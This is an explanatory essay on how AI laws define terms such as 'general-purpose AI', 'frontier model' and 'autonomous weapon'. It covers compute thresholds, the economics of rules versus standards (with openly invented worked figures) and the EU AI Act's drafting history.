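# When to fix definitions in AI regulation and when to leave them open

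## What does a legal definition decide, and how can it be left open?

Laws and treaties on artificial intelligence depend on a few terms, such as "general-purpose AI", "frontier model" and "autonomous weapon". Engineers, companies and governments disagree about what these terms mean, and the technology keeps changing. Drafters can fix a term's meaning at the start, leave it open, or name a body to settle it later. Their choice determines which companies and products the law covers, and any of these choices can keep a rule adaptable or delay it.

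Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, falls inside one law's definition but outside another's. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

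According to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025), a developer that brings a model of this size to the European market must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, deliberately attack it to find weaknesses, report serious incidents to the European Commission and protect it from theft. In California, the same model does not by itself subject its developer to any of Senate Bill 53's duties for frontier models.

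### Scope, ambiguity and vagueness

A scope definition decides who or what a law applies to, and duties are what the law requires of them. Legislators can change a law's effect through either, but a change of scope is easier to overlook. For example, raising a compute threshold frees a whole group of developers from every duty without changing the text of the duties. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a review of 101 definitions of advanced AI, adds that a statutory definition sets the limits of the enforcing agency's authority. An agency may therefore have no power over a model it is convinced is dangerous.

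Terms can be unclear in two ways, which need different fixes. A word is ambiguous when it has several distinct meanings. "AI model" can mean only the trained parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) or, loosely, the whole product that people use. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between "model" and "system" inconsistent across them. In one of their cases, regulators argued that the system built by Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, violated privacy rights. The company answered that its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database of faces. Sun and colleagues concede that where Clearview could keep operating depended mostly on differences between privacy laws, so the case illustrates the ambiguity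 but is weaker evidence that the ambiguity does harm.

A term is vague when it has one meaning but it is unclear exactly what that meaning covers. An American energy statute covers "small electric motors", and in 2010 the Department of Energy read this as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to count as small. Both sides knew what a motor was but disagreed about where "small" stops. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, uses this case as a warning for AI statutes. A drafter can remove ambiguity by picking one of a term's meanings, but vagueness remains until someone sets a cutoff, which will then separate motors that are nearly identical.

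### Rules, standards and proxies

Lawyers call a provision a rule if it fixes its content in advance, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does, and a standard if it leaves the content to be judged case by case, as a duty to drive with reasonable care does. A rule is easy to apply and predict, but it will sometimes punish a harmless driver or spare a reckless one. A standard can fit each case, but a driver may not learn what it required until a judge decides the case.

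Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, had both a standard and a rule for the term "dual-use foundation model". The standard covered models that perform well at "tasks that pose a serious risk to security", such as helping a non-expert design a chemical weapon. The rule covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer could check the rule against its own records, but to apply the standard it would have needed experts to agree on how much help is dangerous.

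Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a measurable proxy for the risk that governments want to regulate. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Legislators accept these proxies because capability is harder to measure than compute, and risk is harder still. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but it can generally test capabilities only once the model exists, and the science of measuring risk is even younger.

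A legal definition that relies on a proxy can't guarantee that the proxy will match its target. Maas calls a mismatch "governance misspecification", whether it arises because lawmakers misunderstood the technology at the start or because the technology later changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, cites training compute as a good example of a proxy that can go wrong.

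The arithmetic behind a compute threshold is short. For a standard language model, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the usual approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the model processes in training. The factor of six, as *NITP* (2026) explains, covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the gradient updates. Roughly, each parameter takes part in two operations (a multiplication and an addition) while the model makes its prediction, and in four more while the training procedure traces the error back and works out how to correct it. A model with 10^11 parameters (100 billion) and 10^13 training tokens (10 trillion) therefore needs about

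6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

which is below the European line. With 1.7 × 10^13 tokens the same model would be just above it.

Even a rule this simple needs further definitions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a model pre-trained on 20 trillion tokens, with 550 billion parameters, of which only 55 billion are active for any one token. Counting only the active parameters gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, while counting all of them gives 6.6 × 10^25, well above it. The active count is the right one because inactive parameters do no arithmetic, but a carelessly worded statute could allow the other reading. NVIDIA also trained the model further after pre-training, and a law has to specify whether those later operations count.

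Outsiders also cannot always check a model's total compute. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. In mid-2025, it believed 22 models were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out that they exceeded it.

### Four ways to leave a term open

A term is open when the legal text does not settle its boundary, whether by accident or on purpose. Drafters can leave a term open by not defining it, using a vague standard, delegating the definition, or setting a proxy that someone can override. The EU's AI Act does all four in its rules for general-purpose models.

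The Act puts duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models and defines these as a kind of "AI model", but no article defines "AI model" itself. Courts in many countries fill such a gap with a word's ordinary meaning, which Maas notes may differ from what specialists mean by it. If a company changes the filters around a model but not its parameters, it is unclear whether it has modified the model or only the system, and its duties may depend on the answer. Sun and colleagues propose to count the trained parameters and the architecture as the model, and everything added to them, such as the interface, as part of the system.

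The same definition also uses a vague standard. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" competently. The definition doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, so a regulator has to judge, and a court may then review that judgment. Whether the regulator or the court decides the final meaning varies. In the electric motors case, a federal court in 2011 found the statute unclear and deferred to the department's reading because it was reasonable. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, American courts no longer have to defer to agencies in this way, so a vague word in a federal statute now gives judges more power than it used to.

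A law can leave a definition open by stating who will set or change it, and this delegation can be wide or narrow. The AI Act empowers the Commission to amend the compute threshold as technology develops. Executive Order 14110 went further. It directed the Department of Commerce to write the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and a threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the department issued them. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change only the amounts of compute in the definition, starting in 2027. Explicit delegation is also safer in American courts, because *Loper Bright* does not stop an agency from defining a specific term when Congress has told it to.

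An overridable proxy is a numerical threshold that evidence can displace. The European classification applies automatically above 10^25 FLOP, but according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the provider can contest it with evidence that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", or that the model has them and still presents no systemic risk. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. The threshold can also be overridden in the other direction, because the Commission may designate a model that nobody has notified to it, as the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows, and the model does not have to exceed the compute threshold. The placeholder in Executive Order 14110 could not be overridden this way. The reporting duties did not cover a general-purpose model under 10^26 operations, however capable it was.

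### When to define, and how precisely

Debates about AI law often conflate when to define a term with how precisely to define it. The American placeholder of 2023 and the EU's "significant generality" were both early, but the first was precise and the second loose. Senate Bill 1047 would have produced late but precise numbers. A late definition can also be imprecise. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade before the characterization of 2026, an agreed but nonbinding description.

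Separating the questions helps clarify what an objection is about. Someone who says it is too early to define frontier models may only mean that it is too early to choose a number. A legislature can address that concern by adopting a standard now and setting the number later. But someone who objects to having any scope definition yet is objecting to having the law yet, because nobody can enforce duties without knowing whom they bind.

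### The three disputed terms

The EU's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" requires that the model be general and that others can build it into a variety of products. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Developers first classify their models themselves. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3.0* page, for example, lists that model as a "General Purpose AI Model". Misclassifying a model can now have consequences, because the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

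"Frontier model" refers to the most capable general models, but *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds no single agreed definition of frontier AI. Some definitions are relative. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 accepted one that covers models and systems that match or exceed the most advanced of their day, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes anything no more than a year behind the state of the art. American statutes tend to use a fixed amount of compute instead. Llama 3.1 405B was close to the best models when it was released and is now far behind them, so it no longer meets the relative definitions, but it will always fall on the same side of a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

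An "autonomous weapon" is most commonly described as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. States disagree about how much human involvement takes a weapon out of the category, and about whether the category includes equipment already in service, such as ship-mounted guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. They negotiate in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Nobody has found a measurable quantity that could be used to define these weapons, as compute is used to define frontier models.

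Maas observes that writers often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably, and The Star wrote of "General-purpose AI (GPAI) or foundation models" as if the two were the same. The terms overlap but refer to different properties. A "foundation model" is one that developers train on broad data and adapt to many purposes. "General-purpose" refers to the range of tasks a model can do, and "frontier" to how capable it is compared with its contemporaries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* treats frontier AI as the most capable part of general-purpose AI, and Senate Bill 53 similarly defines a frontier model as a foundation model above a compute threshold. A modest model that translates, summarises and writes code can be general-purpose without being near the frontier, so its developer would no longer be covered if a legislator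 replaced "general-purpose" with "frontier" in a law.

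## What does defining early cost, compared with defining late?

A legislature that defines a legal term at the start pays to work out what the term covers before the first case arises. If it leaves the term open, regulators, courts and companies pay each time they have to decide whether the law covers a particular model. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases an economic analysis on this difference in timing, and later writers on the subject usually start from that analysis.

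Kaplow argues that rules cost more to write than standards but less to apply, because under a standard officials have to work out the content and lawyers have to predict what the officials will decide. The law is written once but applied repeatedly, so the choice depends heavily on how many cases there will be. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a rule, because it costs them less to find out what it requires.

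Kaplow distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. Early definitions are commonly criticized for catching harmless conduct and missing harmful conduct, but much of this criticism is about detail rather than timing. Drafters could write a rule in advance that combines compute, test scores and number of users, and a court applying a standard could look at a single fact. A one-number compute threshold differs from a full expert assessment in detail as well as timing, so comparing the two doesn't show the effect of timing alone.

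### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator has to decide which AI models a law covers. A precise rule takes 900 staff-days to write and 3 staff-days to apply to each model. A standard takes no time to write but 30 staff-days to apply to each model, because experts have to assess each one from scratch. The rule saves 27 staff-days per model, so it makes up for the time spent writing it after 900/27, or about 33, models. That takes 3.3 years if developers release 10 models a year, and less than 7 months if they release 60.

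Wrong decisions cost something too. Suppose each one costs 100 staff-days, through appeals, wasted compliance work or harm that the law should have prevented. Officials applying the standard get 5% of models wrong every year. The rule produces no errors at first, but its error rate rises by 10 percentage points a year as the technology moves away from what the drafters had in mind. After t years, the cost per model is:

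standard: 30 + 0.05 × 100 = 35

rule: 3 + 0.10t × 100 = 3 + 10t

At that moment the rule saves 32 − 10t staff-days per model. Adding up these savings over T years, with n models a year, and subtracting the writing cost gives:

total saving = nT(32 − 5T) − 900

| Years the rule stays in force | Total saving at 10 models a year | Total saving at 60 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −630 | 720 |
| 2 | −460 | 1,740 |
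| 3 | −390 | 2,160 |
| 4 | −420 | 1,980 |
| 5 | −550 | 1,200 |
| 6 | −780 | −180 |

At 10 models a year, the rule never recovers its cost; it would need at least 18. At 60 a year, it recovers its cost within about six months. The total gain peaks after 3.2 years, when the rule is wrong for 32% of models and costs as much per model as the standard does. If the regulator keeps the rule after that, the gain is gone before the end of the sixth year.

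The regulator saves more by rewriting the rule before it gets that bad. If it rewrites the rule every T years, and each rewrite takes another 900 staff-days and brings the error rate back to zero, the average saving per year is n(32 − 5T) − 900/T staff-days, which is highest when T = √(180/n). With 60 models a year (n = 60), the best interval is about 1.7 years, which saves about 880 staff-days a year, compared with about 680 if the regulator waits 3.2 years each time. The best interval is shorter when rewrites take less work. If one took only 100 staff-days, because the regulator was changing a number and not the whole definition, it would be about 7 months.

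### What the example leaves out

The model assigns the same number of staff-days to every error, but wrongly exempting an AI model that helps someone build a weapon is far worse than making a harmless developer file a report. Raising the figure to 1,000 staff-days for all errors roughly illustrates the effect. The rule then becomes worthwhile at 31 AI models a year instead of 18, and at 60 a year the best interval between rewrites falls below 7 months. Even this understates the problem, because an average per error is a poor guide if one error in several thousand could be a catastrophe. A regulator worried about such cases would want a way to regulate a dangerous AI model that the rule misses, however much staff time the rule saves in an ordinary year.

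It also assumes that developers don't react to the rule. A company that knows the threshold can train a model just below it, which makes the error rate rise faster than it would from technological change alone. Developers can game standards too. Kaplow's comparison assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge, but a developer usually knows its own costs better than the regulator does and can exaggerate them when arguing about what is reasonable. It is hard to say in general which kind of gaming does more harm.

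Finally, the model includes only the regulator's time. Suppose each developer had to spend 11 more staff-days on legal advice under the standard than under the rule. With those days included, the rule would take less time overall than the standard even at 10 models a year, provided the regulator kept it for about four years. Eleven staff-days is not much for a company deciding whether it may release a product, so including developers' time could easily reverse the result for a law that covers few models.

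Some legal uncertainty may be useful, though. *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty* (Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci, 2024) shows that it can help a simple standard fit people in different circumstances, partly by smoothing out sudden jumps in their incentives. A developer that knows it is just under a compute threshold has no legal reason to take extra care, but it has some reason if it isn't sure where the threshold is. This supports a law that clearly covers some cases and is uncertain at the boundary, much more than one under which nobody knows whether they are covered.

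### More cases, faster change

The example combines two forces that Fon and Parisi, in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, put into a general model. They extend Kaplow's analysis, in which the number of cases matters most, by adding the speed at which a law becomes obsolete. In simplified form, the lawmaker chooses the level of detail, s, that maximises

N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

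N is the number of times officials apply the law, V is its value each time, ω is the rate at which it becomes obsolete, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of deciding a case. More detail makes the law more valuable and each case less costly to decide, but it also makes the law more costly to write. Lawmakers should keep adding detail until the cost of writing more equals the value it adds plus the decision costs it saves.

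More cases then justify more detail, and faster obsolescence justifies less. AI is what Fon and Parisi call a "booming area", where both rise together, and their model gives no general answer there. With the invented figures, if the rule's error rate rose by 20 percentage points a year instead of 10, the rule would need to cover about 36 AI models a year instead of 18 to be worthwhile. The number of models therefore has to grow about as fast as the rate at which the rule goes out of date, so an argument for waiting has to consider that number as well as the speed of AI progress.

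Fon and Parisi support the model by counting provisions in European civil codes. The French code of 1804 and the Italian code of 1865 each had 5 provisions on torts (the law of accidents and other civil wrongs). The German code of 1900 had 30, and drafts from 2004 had 54 in Israel and 62 for Europe. They argue that the industrial revolution changed accidents too quickly for detailed rules, and that detail returned once change slowed. Property law also fits the model, growing from 194 provisions to 278 to 442 as Europe moved away from feudalism.

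The evidence is weaker than it looks. Fon and Parisi say that agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, also became more detailed as commerce stabilised. But their counts of provisions are 26, 26, 17, 14 and then 48 in the European draft, so only the last fits. The number of provisions is also a crude measure of detail. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, notes that some scholars use obsolescence to explain past rule changes, and such an explanation is easy to supply afterwards. Fon and Parisi themselves urge caution in using the historical patterns to guide lawmakers today.

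The model also implies that a law should contain less detail when it is harder to amend, which is a reason to keep compute figures out of statutes that only a legislature can change. It implies that a law should contain more detail where specialised courts apply it, but this follows from an assumption that specialists gain more from detailed provisions than generalists do. The opposite seems at least as likely for a technical regulator such as the EU's AI Office, whose staff are probably better than an ordinary judge at applying a loose standard.

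### Collingridge's dilemma

A government may no longer be able to act by the time it has the information it wants, and costs per case don't measure that risk. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people need to know about them while they can still change the technology, but early on they lack that knowledge. By the time the need for change is clear, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge is quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how control is lost as people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology and groups form around it that have an interest in keeping it going.

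Collingridge was writing about technologies, and a legal definition is much easier to change than a technology. A government can replace 10^25 with 10^26 in one line, but it can't easily withdraw a model that thousands of businesses have built into their products. So the dilemma is a stronger argument against postponing the duties than against postponing the exact number. Collingridge favored decisions that people can correct later, which fits a law that imposes duties early and keeps its scope definition easy to revise.

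A rule with a definition that is easy to correct can also be easy to cancel. The placeholder threshold in Executive Order 14110 was about as easy to correct as a definition can be, but the order itself was just as easy to cancel, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

### The case for defining early

One argument for an early definition is that it gives companies notice of whether a law will apply to them, so they can plan. For this to work, companies must be able to apply the definition to themselves before they commit money, and the definition must last as long as their plans. Compute thresholds meet the first condition fairly well, provided the law makes clear which operations count. Their record on the second is mixed. The 2023 executive order, for example, was revoked before a two-year project planned around it could have finished.

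Another argument for defining early is that officials can't favour one company over another if everyone faces the same published line. But the line treats companies equally only in what it measures, and two models with identical compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A standard can account for this difference, but different officials may reach different answers. That risk is serious when dozens of courts apply the same words and smaller when a single office handles every case, so equal treatment supports early definition most strongly in countries that leave AI law to many separate judges.

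The third argument, which borrows from Collingridge, is that an industry will have less reason and less ability to lobby over definitions if a legislature sets them before the industry knows what it stands to lose. Of the three arguments, this one is the weakest for AI because it assumes that the interested companies are still weak or undecided. That may be true of a new industry made up of small firms, but Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the largest companies in the world before any legislature drafted a definition of a frontier model.

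Early drafters also depend on the industry for information. Mahoney and Sanchirico point out in *General and Specific Legal Rules* that a rule tailored to one activity makes good use of facts about that activity. But the rule maker typically gets those facts from the companies it regulates, which may try to shape the rule to suit themselves. Fewer independent experts are available to check what the companies say when drafting happens early. A general definition gives companies less detail to influence during drafting, although they can try again when the regulator interprets it.

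Revising a definition also reopens it to lobbying. Gersen argues that temporary laws differ systematically from permanent ones in how they affect lobbying. Formally, the two differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but a law that will lapse gives interest groups a fixed date to organise around and gives legislators a chance to extract favours from them. The worked example included no cost for lobbying, so rewriting the definition every 1.7 years cost little.

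### The case for defining late

The main argument for waiting is that lawmakers will know more later. Economists have made a precise version of this argument for business investment. McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* studies irreversible projects whose costs and benefits fluctuate. A company that invests as soon as benefits exceed costs gives up the chance to wait and see, which is itself valuable. In the paper's simulations, under ordinary assumptions, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the costs.

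Suppose, again with invented figures, that a definition takes 900 staff-days to write. There is an even chance that its proxy tracks risk, in which case the definition is worth 2,400 staff-days. Otherwise it is worth nothing. Defining now has an expected value of 0.5 × 2,400 − 900 = 300 staff-days. If lawmakers wait a year and learn whether the proxy tracks risk, they write the definition only if it does, for an expected value of 0.5 × (2,400 − 900) = 750 staff-days. Waiting is better if the average loss from a year without a definition is less than the difference, 450 staff-days.

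Fagan and Khan report four conditions that favour delay in a model of lawmaking along these lines: lawmakers can't recover what they spend on making the law, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value grows over time, and its immediate benefits are small. For AI, lawmakers can recover part of what they spend on drafting, because much of the technical work carries over to the next version. The value of a rule probably does grow as more companies release capable models.

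The other two conditions are harder to defend. Llama 3.1 405B went from close to the best to far behind in about two years, so knowledge of which models are at the frontier goes out of date quickly, and waiting another year may not make lawmakers any more certain. Whether the immediate benefits are small depends on how much harm current models could do. People who disagree about that will disagree about waiting even if they accept the theory, and this disagreement often underlies arguments about definitions.

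The calculation also assumes that the information arrives whether or not the law exists. Some of it does, because researchers test models and publish their findings. But companies hold much of what a regulator wants to know, and one way to get it is to require them to report incidents and test results. The law must first define what that requirement covers, so a legislature that waits for such information before defining anything may wait a long time. It may also never return to the subject, because legislatures have limited time and a postponed bill has to compete with newer, urgent issues.

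*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* links how long lawmakers should wait to how precise the law will be. In a fast-changing field, they gain by waiting for information before they write a specific rule. A less precise law keeps some flexibility after enactment, so the delay should be shorter. The option value of waiting is therefore a good reason to delay setting a number such as 10^26, but a poor reason to delay a broadly worded definition that officials can adapt as they learn. Molk (2023) offers regulators several ways to apply option theory, from simple rules of thumb to full decision trees and pricing the option itself. For definitions of AI, using the simple versions seems more honest, since nobody has good figures for the elaborate ones.

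The other argument for waiting is that early definitions get locked in. Lawmakers may find a bad definition hard to replace once companies have built compliance departments around it and other laws have copied it. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the law is to amend, which varies a great deal. The French code's five tort provisions date from an age of horse-drawn transport, and the code is still in force. The European Commission, by contrast, can amend the AI Act's compute threshold without a new act of parliament. Lock-in is therefore a serious objection to putting technical detail in a treaty or a civil code, but a much weaker one where an agency can change the figure. Collingridge's point also applies here, because companies and their customers may be locking in the technology while lawmakers wait to define it.

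### Who decides while a term is open

Even a careful early definition will leave gaps. Pistor and Xu's *Incomplete Law* (2003) starts from the premise that all law is incomplete, since no legislature can foresee every harmful thing people will do. So it matters who has the power to fill the gaps and enforce the result. Their companion paper, *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (2002), distinguishes courts, which act only once someone else brings a case, from regulators, which can act on their own initiative. If only courts can fill the gaps, the law may fail to deter harmful conduct, because nobody learns that the conduct is forbidden until the damage has happened. Regulators can step in earlier, but they are expensive and sometimes stop harmless activity.

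The risk of leaving a term open depends on whether an agency or only the courts can interpret it. If an agency can question developers before release, it can settle many doubtful cases before they cause harm. If only courts can decide what a term like "serious risk" means, the first authoritative interpretation may come after an accident, and the company involved will say, with some justification, that it had no warning. Pistor and Xu drew their evidence from financial markets, where regulators see many firms and many similar transactions. Frontier AI has few developers and new kinds of product, so a regulator will have fewer past cases to learn from and is more likely to misjudge a new one.

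Leaving a term open also benefits some people more than others. Gersen and Posner (2007), in *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, argue that the date of a law can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the costs and benefits arrive and so who gets them. Suppose a legislature postpones its definition of a frontier model by a year and exempts models already on the market by then. Developers that are ready to release in that year avoid the duties, while competitors a year behind have to meet them. Both groups may say they want a better definition, but the delay helps only the first. The public bears whatever risk the exempt models carry.

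## How was "general-purpose AI" defined during the drafting of the EU AI Act?

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no category for general-purpose AI. Negotiators rewrote the definitions several times, and the final Act has two tiers of general-purpose models. The Commission proposes EU laws, and then the Council of national ministers and the elected European Parliament each adopt a position. The three institutions negotiate a common text in meetings called trilogues.

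The table shows how the main versions apply to three products: a service that turns speech into text, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and the language model behind the chatbot if its developer sells it separately.

| Version | Speech-to-text service | Chatbot | Language model on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Main duties only if its purpose is high-risk | Main duties only if its purpose is high-risk | No separate category |
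| Slovenian presidency, November 2021 | Exempt | Exempt | No duties |
| Council, December 2022 | Covered if it could serve a high-risk use | Covered if it could serve a high-risk use | Unclear, as the rules are for systems |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Probably not general-purpose | General-purpose system | Foundation model with its own duties |
| Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Probably not general-purpose | General-purpose system | Basic duties, and more above 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users |
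| Draft of 6 December 2023 | Probably not general-purpose | General-purpose system | Basic duties, and more above 10^25 FLOP |

### A list of techniques

The Commission defined an AI system as software that uses "techniques and approaches listed in Annex I" to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The annex listed machine learning, logic-based methods such as expert systems, and statistical approaches. Read literally, this covered a program that fits a trend line to past sales to predict next month's. The definition was broad and fairly precise, and it was easy to change because the Commission would have had the power to update the list.

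Most duties applied only to high-risk systems, and a system's risk depended on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider intended. For example, the same ranking software was high-risk if it was intended for job applicants but not if it was intended for holiday photos.

This approach worked badly for tools with no particular purpose. A developer could sell one without taking on the high-risk duties, and a customer that adapted it to a high-risk use would become the legal provider. Mozilla (2022) objected that the customer would have to "shoulder all responsibilities of the provider". A small company that adapted another firm's language model for recruitment would have been responsible for training it had not done and might know little about.

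Some governments also wanted a different definition of AI itself. In comments circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Bulgaria asked for wording close to that of the EU's expert group on AI, under which a system "displays intelligent behaviour by analysing its environment". Officials would have found this definition harder to apply than one based on techniques, because they can look up which technique a program uses but would have to argue about whether its behaviour is intelligent.

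### First exempt, then covered

The presidency of the Council of the European Union passes to a different government every six months, and that government drafts the Council's compromises. Slovenia drafted the Council's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, after 18 member states sent written comments. To exclude traditional software, the text limited AI to systems that infer how to reach a goal "using learning, reasoning or modelling".

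Slovenia also introduced the category of general-purpose AI systems, to exempt them. Under a new Article 52a, selling or using one would "not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act, on the grounds that it had no intended purpose in the legal sense. A recital (a non-binding paragraph that guides interpretation) described these systems as able to perform "generally applicable functions". Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the examples, which include speech recognition, translation and question answering. Anyone who built such a system into a high-risk product would still have had to meet the duties for that product.

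France, which held the presidency in the first half of 2022, reversed the exemption in May. According to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022), the French draft deleted Article 52a and made general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" subject to some of the Act's duties. The description of a general-purpose system barely changed. France kept the phrase "generally applicable functions" and added that the provider must intend the system to perform them.

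The wording of the definition had barely changed, but its effect on developers had reversed. In November 2021 a developer would have wanted the definition to be as wide as possible, because everything inside it was exempt, but six months later would have wanted it narrow, because it now brought duties. A lobbyist's position on a definition is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which duties came with it at the time.

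### The Council postpones the duties

The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency. It defined a general-purpose AI system as one that its provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions" and that people may use "in a plurality of contexts". The examples again included speech recognition and pattern detection, so the definition covered fairly narrow tools as well as chatbots. The Council also removed the annex of techniques and wrote machine learning and logic-based approaches into the definition of AI. It left out statistical approaches, so the definition no longer covered the sales forecast.

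General-purpose systems that could serve a high-risk use would have to meet some of the high-risk requirements. But the Council left it to the Commission to adapt those requirements through a further legal act, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. A provider could avoid the requirements by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith. Because the governments had settled the scope definition but not the duties, a developer could tell that the law would cover its product but not what it would have to do.

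The plan to postpone the duties predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, six days before the Council adopted this position. Mozilla's paper quotes the same definition from a draft of October 2022, and Agence Europe traces the plan for a later act to earlier Czech drafts, so the release of ChatGPT can't explain the postponement. Governments may have disagreed about the duties or wanted room to adapt them, but neither the reports nor the text shows which.

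### Parliament regulates the model

The Council adopted a definition of "general purpose AI" in December 2022. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. In April, ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, wrote that the meaning of "general purpose AI" was still under discussion.

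Parliament adopted its own position on 14 June 2023, with two new definitions. One defined a general-purpose AI system as one that people could use in applications "for which it was not intentionally and specifically designed". This wording probably excluded the speech-to-text service, which does what its developer designed it to do.

Parliament's other definition covered foundation models, which the Council had not regulated. Parliament borrowed the term from researchers at Stanford and applied it to an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. This put the model behind ChatGPT in a separate legal category from the chatbot. The model's developer would have to assess risks, manage training data, reduce energy use and register it, even if nobody used it for anything high-risk.

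Parliament's wording had two weaknesses. It didn't distinguish models by capability, so a modest model trained on broad data was in the same category as the most capable models. It also depended on what the developer had designed the model to do, so a developer whose model turned out more general than planned could have argued that the model fell outside the definition.

### Officials propose a compute threshold

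Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023 and had to combine a Council text about systems with a Parliament text about models. Its note of 17 October, the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023), suggested regulating both. It proposed defining a foundation model as one able to "competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks" and dropped Parliament's conditions about training data and design. Under this proposal, the Commission would later adopt benchmarks for the number of tasks and the level of competence.

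The note also proposed an upper tier of "very capable" foundation models. It meant models that exceeded the state of the art and had abilities that researchers might not fully understand yet. Officials acknowledged that nobody had tools to predict or measure such capabilities, and suggested training compute as a proxy. They didn't give a number, but said the threshold should match the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, so that it would cover the most advanced models when the Act entered into force.

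Officials also listed the proxy's limitations: it rested on "very recent research", the calculations came only from large language models, and models were becoming more efficient. The officials therefore proposed that providers could contest the classification, that a new AI Office could add models below the threshold, and that the Commission would update the threshold. All three proposals are in the adopted Act in some form. This is the best-documented case in the Act's history of drafters deliberately leaving a term open, because the officials recorded their reasons at the time.

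Besides compute, the note suggested measuring a model by the amount of its training data or the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on it. Extra duties would have applied to general-purpose systems once they reached 10,000 business users or 45 million end users. Both figures were in brackets to show that they were provisional.

### Three governments object

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing legal obligations for foundation models. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they instead proposed codes of conduct, which would initially carry no sanctions. They wanted developers to publish "model cards", short descriptions of what a model can and can't do.

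TechInformed, citing Reuters, quotes the governments as arguing in the paper that the Act regulates "the application of AI and not the technology as such", because the risks lie in how people use it. The 2021 proposal followed the same logic, which leaves little need to define a general-purpose model.

The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* adds a commercial reason. An earlier proposal would have made a code binding only on the largest providers, most of them American. The three governments worried that customers would trust smaller European providers less if the code didn't bind them. On this reasoning, defining the scope narrowly can hurt the companies it exempts.

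Others attributed the paper to lobbying. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) wrote that month that the governments were acting under pressure from their domestic AI companies. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, develops this explanation using drafts, position papers and records of lobbying meetings. Wang argues that EU lawmakers resisted intense lobbying by Google, Microsoft and other multinationals until June 2023, and gave way only after small European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha became involved. The small developers had better access to national governments, and their information seemed more credible.

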